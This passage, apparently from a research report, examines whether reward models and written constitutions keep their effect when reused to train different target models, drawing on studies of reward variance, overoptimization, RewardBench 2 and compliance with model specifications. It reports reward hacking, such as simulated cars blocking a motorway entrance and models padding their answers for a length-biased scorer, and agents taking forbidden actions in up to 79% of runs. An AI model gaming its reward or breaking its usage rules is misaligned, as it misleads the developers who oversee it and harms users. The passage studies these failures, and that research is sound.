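Even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can be a poor choice. Perfect accuracy is enough when an integrator only picks the best of several answers, since the pick depends on nothing but the order. Reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between scores. Razin and colleagues measure these with the *reward variance*, the spread of scores over the answers that the target model π is likely to write:

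$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

where *r̄*(*x*) is the average score of π's answers to prompt *x*. Training makes an answer more likely when its score is above this average and less likely when it is below. If all the likely answers score about the same, there is little to push on, and training crawls.

Their first theorem makes this exact. Let *t* be the training time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by a chosen amount. Then

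$$t \;\ge\; C\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where π₀ is the target model before training. The factor *C* depends on the size of the improvement, λ, the maximum length of an answer, and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights. The bound holds for the true reward as well as for the reward model's own score. Low variance makes the initial push small, and the proof shows that it also stops the push from growing quickly later on.

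Suppose a target model gives two answers to a prompt equally often. One reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Each score is 0.4 from the average, so the variance is 0.4² = 0.16. Another reward model scores them 0.52 and 0.48, for a variance of 0.02² = 0.0004. Both reward models score the better answer higher, so they are equally accurate. But the second variance is 400 times smaller. The minimum training time grows with the cube root of that ratio, so it is about 7.4 times longer with the second reward model if everything else is equal.

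Multiplying the narrow scores by 20 would probably not help. Razin and colleagues tried this kind of rescaling in preliminary experiments, and the pattern stayed the same. In practice, a developer estimates each push from a small sample of answers, and multiplying the scores also multiplies the noise. Razin and colleagues also put all reward models on a common scale before comparing variances, using scores for the target model's own answers to many prompts. Low variance in their experiments therefore means that scores differed much more between prompts than between answers to the same prompt.

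Variance also depends on which answers the target model tends to write, so no single reward model is best for every target. For example, a prompt may have two excellent answers, and a reward model may give the first a score of 1 and everything else −1. If a target model already writes the first answer 20% of the time, the variance is 0.64 and training can move quickly. If another writes it once in 10,000 tries, the variance is about 0.0004 and training hardly moves, even if the two models were equally good at the start. A reward model that favoured the other excellent answer could have the opposite effect. Razin and colleagues prove that the difference in training time can be arbitrarily large.

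All the proofs make the simplifying assumption that the developer computes each push exactly and takes tiny steps. The bound on training time covers ordinary language models, but the theorem about different target models covers only *tabular* ones, which have a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. Learning about one answer therefore teaches a tabular model nothing about similar answers. Real networks generalise, which could soften the effect or make it worse.

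Experiments on small models support this. Razin and colleagues built a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by shrinking the gaps between scores on half of the prompts. It improved Pythia-2.8B more slowly than reward models that misranked at least a third of the pairs of Pythia's own answers. Across the reward models they tried, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the true improvement after one pass through the data, while accuracy on the public data had a correlation of −0.51. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial reward model, and they warn that accuracy does not always predict improvement so poorly. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. Accuracy also mattered more as training went on, and some of the less accurate reward models produced fast early gains that later levelled off or reversed.

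Variance is at least easy to check. Razin and colleagues estimated it from 500 prompts with ten answers each, and an integrator could do the same before starting a training run. But the result would apply only to that target model, and it would be a better guide to the speed of training than to its safety. An integrator who found training slow might well run it for longer or lower λ, which would take it outside the conditions the certifier had tested.

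### When a wrong score does no harm

Accuracy may be a weak guide partly because it counts every mistake equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows which mistakes matter during training. The effect of a wrong score depends largely on the average score of the target model's answers and how often the model writes the wrongly scored answer.

Suppose version 2.1 of the reward model scores a wrong dose 0.3 when it should score it −1. Before training, model A's answers to the question average 0.5. The wrong dose scores below that average, so training generally makes it rarer and the mistake is harmless. Model B's answers average 0.1, so the wrong dose scores above average and training can make it more common, at least until the average passes 0.3. If model B also starts out giving the wrong dose far more often than the right one, it can keep doing so for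 a long time during training. Both buyers have the same reward model and would see the same list of known errors.

A scoring error can even help training. In one simulation, Shang and colleagues gave the best answer a reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all others −1. When the model began with a strong tendency to write the mediocre answer, training made that answer even more likely and then stalled. When the researchers wrongly scored the mediocre answer −1, training led directly to the best one. For a medical assistant, the mediocre answer might be a vague suggestion to ask a pharmacist, which is easy to produce and safe enough to get a decent score.

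They also prove that a wrong score has a negligible effect if the target model almost never writes the answer in question. This holds only for a limited amount of training, so it doesn't contradict Fluri and colleagues, whose hidden flaws involve exactly such answers. The longer the training, the rarer the answer has to be at the start, with the permitted probability shrinking exponentially. A flaw that has a negligible effect in a short test run could therefore surface in a longer one.

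Shang and colleagues used this theory to design a better test. Their *harm-aware accuracy* does not penalize a wrong ranking if the worse answers all score below the target model's average. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Test questions from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark, predicted the results much less well than questions from the training prompts.

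The theory behind the measure covers a single prompt and a simpler kind of model than a neural network, so the modest results are not very surprising. But they suggest that a certifier can't yet fix the accuracy test by weighting its mistakes differently.

### How far training can go

The amount of training matters as well as its direction. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) set up what became the standard experiment on overoptimization. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in bulk, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They had it rank 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of the rankings. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the gold one.

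The gold score rose and then fell. Write *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so that *d* measures how far the model has drifted. The gain in gold score was close to

$$G(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\ \text{ for best-of-}n,\qquad G(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning}$$

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-*n*, the gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gains lasted longer. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-*n* formula on choices among up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results with 60,000.

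Noise in the scores explains part of this pattern. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and the two vary equally, only half of any gain in score is real. But noise of this kind would never make real quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better, which is true up to a point, and keep rewarding length far beyond that point.

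Gao and colleagues found that target models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights peaked at almost the same drift, with a nearly identical gap between promised and actual quality. If this held generally, a certifier could measure the safe amount of drift once and print it on the certificate, but they tried only two sizes, from one family of models with the same preparation. They also found that the KL penalty worked like stopping early, limiting the drift without improving quality at any given amount of drift. They cautioned that this might depend on their settings, and that models capable of deliberately exploiting a reward model could break the pattern.

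Later work has confirmed the rise and fall in other settings. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, ran 30,400 small simulations, such as finding a path through a grid, and saw true reward drop in 19.3% of them, so the fall is common but not inevitable. They explain it geometrically, treating all possible behaviors as a solid with flat faces and the proxy and true rewards as two directions in space. If the directions are fairly close, moving along the proxy direction also raises the true reward at first. When training reaches a face, it has to turn and slide along it, and the new path may lead away from the true goal. They use this to derive a stopping point that provably avoids the drop.

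*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on ranked pairs without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

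It is still unclear whether larger target models are more prone to the problem. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) lists mixed evidence. More capable agents often exploited badly specified rewards more, the two model sizes Gao tested behaved alike, and in one study of direct methods a model with 6.9 billion weights overoptimised less than one with 1 billion. A certifier therefore can't assume that a result from a small test model either overstates or understates the problem for a large one.

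The most useful recent result for someone writing conditions of use comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They asked how much drift a given amount of ranked data can support. In their mathematical model, the gain in true quality is at most about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

where *M* is the number of ranked pairs, *K* is the permitted KL divergence, σ is the spread in quality among answers, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* passes log(*pM*), more drift brings no benefit and risks overoptimization. Extra data raises the ceiling slowly. If *p* is 1, going from 30,000 pairs to 300,000 raises it by only about 11%. In experiments with a 70-billion-weight gold model and up to 300,000 pairs, the best achievable gain followed the predicted curve closely.

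A certificate could include some of these quantities. The seller knows *M*, and the integrator can measure *K* during training, but *p* is harder to determine. Aouad and colleagues use it as a stylised measure of how well rankings for some prompts carry over to others. With 300,000 pairs, the limit on *K* is about 12.6 if *p* is 1 and about 5.7 if *p* is 0.001, while picking the best of 16 answers uses about 1.8. A company that trains a medical assistant with a reward model built on general chat may have a much lower limit than the number of pairs suggests. The experiments don't show how the limit changes with a new target model, because Aouad and colleagues took every answer from one language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and selected or reweighted its answers without training it.

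## What happened when reward models were reused?

The most direct way to find out how a reward model affects a new target model is to train the target with it. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) did this with 17 reward models and compared the results with the reward models' scores on an ordinary accuracy test. The test has 1,865 prompts on subjects such as facts, maths and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores about 25%.

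### Choosing answers and training models

Malik and colleagues first used reward models only to choose answers. They had Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, write 16 answers to each question from seven public tests of maths, coding, factual recall and other skills. For each of 113 reward models, they kept the answers it scored highest. The reward models' results on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they selected.

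An integrator that only needs to pick the best of several answers can therefore use the benchmark as a guide. But the figure comes from one target model, which the researchers chose because it was fairly weak. Stronger models got so many answers right that choosing among their answers hardly mattered. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models fit individual users' tastes, reports much weaker rank correlations, 0.26 for choosing answers and 0.37 for training.

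For the training experiment, Malik and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train Tulu 3 8B SFT separately with each of the 17 reward models. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table shows five of the results. "Tulu" and "Skywork" in the second column are two collections of ranked answers, and the training prompts came from the Tulu collection.

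| Reward model built from | Ranked answers | RewardBench 2 score | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Both | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Nine of the reward models came from the Tulu lineage and had learned from the Tulu rankings. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, yet the target model scored between 59.5 and 60.7 with every one of them. Within this group, a buyer would have gained nothing by paying for a higher benchmark score. The benchmark did identify three reward models that the researchers had deliberately spoiled with reversed rankings.

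The three reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores of all 17 and were the best at choosing among 16 answers, but they did badly when used for training. The target model scored 54.5 when trained with the top scorer, about the same as the 54.2 it scored with one of the spoiled reward models. Reward models trained only on the Skywork rankings also lagged, even when they came from the right lineage. A certificate based on how well a reward model chooses answers would therefore have misled an integrator who wanted to train a model.

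The mismatched models, Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, were both built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training, so a shared base model is not enough to make a reward model suitable.

Malik and colleagues repeated the Llama-based runs with a weaker drift penalty and saw the same gap. But they used only five mismatched reward models and one target model. They also left out reward models that split text into tokens differently from Tulu, because these are harder to use with PPO, so the experiment can't show how a reward model from an unrelated family would have performed. It also doesn't establish why lineage matters, although preferences that a reward model inherits from its base model may be part of the reason.

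### The recipe or the finished weights

Malik and colleagues advise developers to use the recipe of a benchmark's top reward model (its ranked data, training method and settings) to build a new reward model that suits their own setup. They advise against reusing the top model's checkpoint, or finished weights.

This advice is awkward for anyone who sells finished reward models. A seller who followed it would license the data and instructions instead, and each integrator would build a reward model from its own starting model. The seller would have to hand over its ranked answers, which may be its most valuable asset. Alternatively, the seller could build a separate reward model for each customer, if customers were willing to share their models.

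Under either arrangement, the certifier would probably never test the reward model that trains model B. It could certify the recipe, but the same recipe gives different results with different starting models. When Malik and colleagues used both collections of rankings, their best reward model built from Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 89.8 on the safety questions, while the best one built from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 79.8.

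Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, tested a method on two model families. The method trains a small classifier to distinguish example answers written by GPT-5.1 from the target model's own answers. The classifier uses eight features, including helpfulness, harmlessness and length. The reward for an answer is log *D*, where *D* is the classifier's probability that the answer is one of the examples, so answers that resemble the examples get higher rewards.

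The recipe worked well with Qwen2.5-3B. After ordinary training on the example answers, the model won 79.0% of its comparisons with the original Qwen model, excluding ties. Reinforcement learning with the new reward raised this to 85.8%. With Google's Gemma 3 4B, the corresponding figures were 50.1% and 61.8%, and reinforcement learning improved only the answers written for children. The recipe helped both models, but a buyer could not have predicted the size of Gemma's gain from the Qwen result.

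In the successful Qwen run, the developers kept retraining the classifier on the target model's latest answers. When they froze it instead, the win rate fell to 58.1%, below its level before reinforcement learning. The frozen classifier had learned to favour longer answers, and the average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480. Without length as a feature, the win rate was 83.7% with the frozen classifier and 84.6% with the updated one. So a frozen reward model can work well if it lacks an easy flaw to exploit. A seller who supplies only finished weights can't update them during a customer's training run, and a certifier can't test later versions in advance.

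### Freezing a reward model and starting again

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) studied the reuse of reward models in simulated worlds. In the method it examined, an agent and a reward model are trained together. The agent acts, a rater compares samples of its behavior, the reward model learns from the comparisons, and the agent trains on the reward model's new scores. Developers usually report how well this original agent performs.

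McKinney and colleagues instead used what they call relearning. They froze the finished reward model, trained a new agent from random weights and measured its true performance. This *relearning test* is closer to what a buyer does. They could measure true performance exactly, because they had written the true reward themselves and used it to simulate the rater.

In the HalfCheetah environment, which simulates a running robot, the researchers varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. They kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they built ten reward models and trained five new agents on each. When the original agents trained longer, they performed better, but the new agents trained on the resulting reward models performed worse.

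The likely reason is that a well-trained agent rarely performs badly, so most of the comparisons involve good behavior and the reward model learns little about the clumsy movements a new agent makes at first. McKinney and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and they did not see a significant effect of this kind in their tabular environments, which are simple worlds with a separate score for each state.

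In one of these simple worlds, an agent earned its reward by staying in the inner of two rooms. The original agents spent little time in the outer room, so the reward model had little data about it and sometimes wrongly gave it high scores. Some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, and some of those earned almost nothing. When the scores of five separately trained reward models were averaged, every new agent did at least as well as its original. Averaging hardly affected the original agents, so a developer who watched only those would have missed its benefit.

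These failures may be milder in language models, because they start from pretrained weights and the drift penalty keeps them close to their starting behavior. But a seller who developed a reward model alongside its own assistant could truthfully report that the assistant behaves well, and an integrator would still learn little about how another model trained with that reward model will behave.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, had more success. They started with flawed reward functions that people had written by hand. One of these rewarded self-driving cars for the average speed of traffic, and the cars learned to block a motorway entrance so that nobody could merge. The researchers compared such behavior with that of a reference agent and used simulated preferences to learn a correction:

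$$r_{\text{repaired}} = r_{\text{written}} + g$$

The training method keeps the correction *g* small wherever the written reward already ranks behavior correctly. It mostly lowers scores that were too high.

The repaired rewards reliably trained new agents from different random starting points. Training for longer gave the same or better results in simulations of traffic and pandemic policy. In the third simulation, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, the repair worked for the amount of training the researchers used while developing it, but performance eventually got worse with longer training. This is another reason for the conditions of use to limit training.

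Integrators may also choose a different training algorithm, which is a larger change than a new random seed. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested how much the choice of algorithm matters in a small grid world where an agent has to find water before it can eat. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

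They tried 5,196 reward functions with different settings of one algorithm, training ten agents each time, and ranked the reward functions by the results. Changing how strongly the agent valued future rewards changed the ranking almost completely, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With a smaller set of reward functions and four different algorithms, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

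Experienced people made the same mistake. Booth and colleagues asked 30 reinforcement learning practitioners to design a reward for this task. Of these, 22 tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts. Fifteen of those 22 had rejected an earlier version that did much better with another standard algorithm.

These were handwritten rewards in a single toy world, so the numbers don't apply directly to language models. The scores also sum performance over all of training, so a low score could reflect slow learning instead of bad final behavior. Still, a certifier who tested version 2.1 only with PPO should name PPO in the conditions of use.

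### Accurate judges and effective trainers

By October 2026, similar evidence existed for generative reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) built judges that compare two short stories and used them to train story-writing models. One type of judge gives only its verdict, and the other writes out its reasoning first. All the models came from the Qwen3 family.

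Like Gao and colleagues, the researchers used a large "gold" model as their standard. They trained it on Reddit votes, and its choices matched the votes on 79% of new pairs. They trained smaller judges on the gold model's choices. During training, a target model wrote two stories for each prompt, a small judge chose one, and the target model became more likely to write stories like it. The gold model then rated the results.

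At every size, reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than verdict-only judges did, but the verdict-only judges trained better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons. The average gap at the writers' best points was 126 Elo, which means winning about two comparisons in three. Five of the eight gaps were clearly larger than the statistical noise.

The verdict-only judge's advantage and the safe length of training also depended on the target model. With judges of 4 billion weights, the advantage grew from −35 Elo for the smallest target model, which is within the noise, to 302 for the largest. With the reasoning judge, the two smallest target models were still near their best when training ended at about 460 steps, while the largest peaked at around step 130 and then declined. Gao and colleagues had found that two sizes of target model peaked at almost the same drift from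 their starting points. Both results could be right, because larger models may drift further in each step. But if a certificate set a maximum number of steps by testing a small model, that limit could be far too high for a large one.

Even between two versions of the same reasoning judge, the less accurate one trained a better writer. That version had completed 250 steps of its own training and agreed with the gold judge 79.2% of the time, while the version from step 300 agreed 82.3% of the time. A seller who released the later version as an upgrade would have given customers a worse training tool.

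The comparison between reasoning and verdict-only judges warrants caution. The researchers also trained the two types differently, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of reasoning. The gold judge is itself verdict-only and may share the preferences of the verdict-only judges. When the researchers had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, the verdict-only side won 42, close to an even split. High ratings also concealed some odd behavior, such as one winning setup in which 94% of the stories began with the same line.

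### Reuse across model families

Despite these failures, developers do train models with reward models from other families. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA turned Alibaba's Qwen3-235B into a generative reward model and used it to train a model of NVIDIA's own design. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes another NVIDIA model trained with a reward model that the company built from Qwen3-235B in the same way. A generative reward model reads ordinary text, so it can split words into tokens differently from the target model.

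NVIDIA presumably would not have repeated the approach if the results had been poor. But it adjusted the raw scores for length and gave a bonus to answers that were both good and concise, to stop the target model from becoming long-winded. Another integrator using the same reward model without these adjustments might get worse results. NVIDIA's repeated use also doesn't show whether a reward model from the target's own lineage would have worked better.

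Wiliński and colleagues provide a more controlled example. In one comparison, they used Google's Gemma 3 27B, without special training, to rate answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained two smaller models on the average of the ratings. One of these, Qwen2.5-3B, comes from a different model family than Gemma. After training, it won 72.4% of comparisons with its original version, which is clear evidence of successful reuse across families.

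The same scorer that had helped Qwen from a different starting point lowered its win rate from 79.0% to 73.8% when Qwen had first learned from the example answers. Under the same treatment, Gemma 3 4B's win rate rose from 50.1% to 75.9%. The judge in all these comparisons was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is also a Google model and may favor the same kinds of answers as the scorer.

Reward models have also worked well when reused without further training. *MASPRM* (2025) presents a reward model that scores the intermediate steps of several cooperating AI agents and guides their search for an answer. The developers trained it on the work of Qwen2.5-1.5B agents, froze it and used it to guide Llama 3.2 3B agents. Accuracy was 8.7 to 13.0 points higher than with a search guided only by the agents' own probabilities. Changing the type of problem reduced the benefit more. On a set of hard maths problems,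 a version trained on easier ones reached 47.9%, compared with 51.8% for a version trained on the hard set and 42.5% with no learned reward model.

Lineage therefore doesn't reliably predict where a reward model will work. Llama-based reward models failed on a close relative, while Gemma and Qwen reward models helped models from other companies. A certificate covering only targets from the same family would have allowed some of the uses that failed and excluded some that succeeded.

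### What a relearning test would cost

The obvious alternative is to test each case. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls a full training run the gold standard for judging a reward model, but "prohibitively expensive", and proposes a set of cheaper tests to predict the run's outcome. A benchmark is far cheaper than a training run. Malik and colleagues' benchmark takes about eight minutes for a reward model with 8 billion weights.

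Whether a certifier could afford relearning tests depends mainly on the size of the target models and the number of runs. Suppose it tests version 2.1 on five starting models, with two values of the drift penalty λ and two training algorithms. That makes 20 combinations, or 100 runs if it repeats each one five times. If a run on a small model takes eight rented processors for a day at $3 per processor-hour, the total is

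$$100 \times 8 \times 24 \times \$3 = \$57{,}600$$

This budget is invented, but a seller whose contracts are worth six or seven figures a quarter could afford it. Target models a hundred times larger would cost roughly a hundred times as much. The certifier might also lack access to them, since the leading companies keep the weights of their best models private.

Checking the answers could cost more than the computing. If the certifier wanted experts to read 3,000 medical answers from each of the 100 trained models, at a minute per answer, the reading would take 5,000 hours. A language model could read them far more cheaply, but then the certificate would depend on the accuracy of another judge.

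Repeated runs are necessary because training can fail by chance, as it did for some of McKinney and colleagues' agents. After three runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63%. Five such runs lower this limit to 45%, and 59 lower it to about 5%. If all 100 runs in the example succeeded, the average failure rate across the 20 combinations would probably be below 3%, but a sixth starting model could still fail every time.

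Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, offer a way to avoid some of the training. The method starts with several models that a developer has already trained from the same frozen copy, each with a different reward. In the ideal case, where training reaches the exact maximum of reward minus drift penalty, the model trained with reward *r*ᵢ is

$$\pi_i(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_i(x,y)/\lambda}$$

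If a new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones, with weights *w*ᵢ, the model it would produce follows directly:

$$\log \pi_{\text{new}} = \log \pi_{\text{ref}} + \sum_i w_i\,(\log \pi_i - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \text{constant}$$

The constant makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to 1. Hamidieh and colleagues found that such combinations often give a good approximation even when the rewards don't add up exactly. They can estimate the weights from a sample of scored answers, without further reinforcement learning.

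This would suit a certifier comparing many reward models on one target model. It would suit a seller with one reward model and many customers less well, because each new target model would first need its own set of trained versions. The prediction could also miss a flaw that none of the earlier rewards shared, such as a high score for one dangerous dose. It could help a certifier decide which full runs to do, but it could not replace them.

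A careful certifier would choose starting models of several lineages and sizes and train them longer than customers are likely to, checking their answers along the way. It could then state how far training went before the answers got worse, and the integrator could stop earlier. Even so, the only relearning test that covers model B is the integrator's own training run. In the invented case, the integrator had already paid for that run. It still had to ask model B enough questions about medicines, and check the doses, before offering it to the public.

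## Do written specifications and classifiers behave the same in a new system?

A certifier can check the scores a reward model produces, but a constitution has no outputs of its own. When an integrator moves a constitution from one model to another, only the wording is certain to stay the same. Researchers have studied what happens to the behavior either by comparing many finished models against one text or by training several models on one text.

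### One text and many models

The simplest comparison is between models from one company. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the 596 short conversations that OpenAI published in March to test 225 clauses of its Model Spec. In one, a developer tells the model to reply only ever with a single haiku, and a user then asks for three. The model complies if it replies with one haiku. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, OpenAI o3 in 80% and GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, while two later models scored 84% and 87%.

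OpenAI wrote this text for its own models, but their failure rate still ranged from 11% to 28%. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such requests occur. OpenAI had also changed the text after training the older models.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against three documents: OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's 2023 constitution and 23 rules that Google DeepMind wrote in 2022 for a chatbot called Sparrow. For the main result, each developer's models were judged by its own model against its own document, so a low score could not be blamed on a rival's judge. Anthropic's models complied 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. The Google figure is hard to interpret because the Sparrow rules are older than the Gemini models tested.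 Ahmed and colleagues also chose prompts that would draw out a mix of good and bad replies, so none of these figures estimates how often the models fail in everyday use.

A high score doesn't show that the specification had any effect, because the model might have behaved the same way without it. To address this, Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, also tested models against other companies' specifications. They split OpenAI's and Anthropic's specifications into separate rules and wrote four prompts for each rule, ranging from a plain request to one that pressures the model.

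All the models did better on Anthropic's document than on OpenAI's, including Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 12.3 points higher. Anthropic's text is apparently easier to comply with. After allowing for this, Rhodes and Singer found that Claude Haiku gained 3.8 points on its own maker's text, Claude Sonnet gained 2.5, and GPT-4o lost 2.7. None of these three differences was statistically distinguishable from zero.

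GPT-4o broke OpenAI's hard rules, the ones worded with "must" or "shall", on 36.2% of the prompts, compared with about 19% for the two Claude models. OpenAI released that version of the Model Spec sixteen months after the tested version of GPT-4o, so GPT-4o could not have been trained on it. But GPT-5.5, which came out four months after that version of the Model Spec, still broke 31.7% of the hard rules on a smaller set of prompts, compared with 22% to 23% for the Claude models. These rates are probably too high, because Rhodes and Singer left out 88 rules about prohibited content, which models tend to follow reliably, and their method sometimes dropped a rule's qualifications.

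The range is wider still for agents. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to*, a 2026 forum post, checked 16 models against their own providers' usage policies. It reports forbidden actions in 2% (Opus 4.8) to 79% (Grok 4.3) of runs.

A seller therefore can't use one model's good behavior to prove that the constitution it was trained with works. Another company's model may follow the same constitution just as well without having been trained with it, and the next model trained with it may follow it less well.

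### Conflicts, gaps and differing readings

Some of the variation starts in the documents themselves. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two legitimate values. In one request, somebody who is about to address a board wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs, without any caveats. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each of the two values. The disagreement over request *x* is the larger of the two standard deviations:

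$$D(x)=\max_{v\in\{v_1,v_2\}}\ \mathrm{STD}\big(r^{v}_1,\dots,r^{v}_{12}\big)$$

where *r* is a model's score for value *v*. If six models score 5 and six score 2, *D* is 1.5, the level that Zhang and colleagues treated as high. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement.

Three judge models then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. The judges found fault with all five answers in 0.7% of cases where the models largely agreed, and in 9.7% of cases where they disagreed most. If five quite different answers all fail, there may be no answer that satisfies the spec.

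Zhang and colleagues traced some of these cases to conflicting rules. The Model Spec instructs models to assume that users have good intentions, but it also restricts dangerous information. When a question has both a research use and a harmful one, any answer can break one of these rules. Other cases involved differences of interpretation. Asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model emphasised fairness and another emphasised the market. The judges decided that neither had taken "an objective point of view", though it is not obvious what an objective answer would be.

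The specification also had gaps. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all five models refused, but some added useful safety advice and others offered nothing. The judges passed every reply because the specification gave them no basis for preferring the helpful ones. An integrator could adopt it, pass every compliance test and still have a noticeably worse assistant than its competitor's.

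The judges interpreted the text differently. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the answers and o3 flagged 35.5%. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. The o3 judge found this acceptable because the curriculum contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet judged the omission itself to be a breach of factual accuracy, and people could disagree about this too.

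A strict reading of a specification can also penalize good behavior. The Model Spec told models to give only generic advice in emergencies and to disclaim expertise. Ahmed and colleagues found that judges failed models for explaining how to perform CPR, even though CPR could save a life.

Rhodes and Singer measured how much the choice of judge affects results. On one set of answers, GPT-4o's failure rate on hard rules was 35.0% with their main judge, and 22.5% and 42.5% with two others. The ranking of the models hardly changed. A certificate with a pass mark would have to name the judge as well as the text and the model. A certificate that one model follows a text more closely than another would depend less on the judge, but it would be less useful to an integrator who needs to know whether model B is safe.

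### The same constitution in three models

All of these comparisons used models that their developers had already finished. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) came closer to what an integrator would do. They wrote 11 short constitutions, each describing a character such as "humorous" or "loving" in about ten first-person statements, and trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B on each one.

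In the first stage of training, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, used the constitution to answer a set of prompts in character, and the smaller model learned to prefer those answers to its own. In the second stage, the smaller model wrote 12,000 texts and dialogues in its new character, including descriptions of itself, and trained on them.

To see what had changed, Maiya and colleagues repeatedly asked each model to adopt one of two traits without naming it, and had a judge identify which one it had chosen. This gave a ranking of about 150 traits for each model. The three models came from different companies, but their rankings were much more alike after training on the "loving" constitution, with the average correlation rising from 0.44 to 0.87.

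This is the best evidence that a constitution can carry over, but the text alone did not produce the result. The three models also shared a teacher, prompts and a training procedure, which companies that publish constitutions generally keep to themselves. The procedure made a considerable difference. When the researchers placed trained models in conversations that the original model had begun out of character, Llama's score for returning to the right character rose from 0.79 after the first stage of training to 0.95 after both. Qwen's rose from 0.66 to 0.86 and Gemma's from 0.84 to 0.95.

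An integrator could instead put the constitution in the model's instructions and skip the training, but how well this works depends on the model. A judge found the trained version more coherent than the version that only had instructions in 89% of comparisons for Llama and 93% for Qwen. The figure for Gemma was 57%, within the margin of error of an even split.

The characters mostly affected tone. When asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions of Llama all declined, each in its own style. Getting models to match in tone is much easier than getting them to match on when to give a dose. GLM 4.5 Air was both teacher and judge, which Maiya and colleagues acknowledge could introduce bias. They had also revised the constitutions after seeing how early models turned out, so the wording may suit these three models especially well. A certifier would want to test the text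 on a fourth model that wasn't used in drafting it.

### What a certifier could check in the text alone

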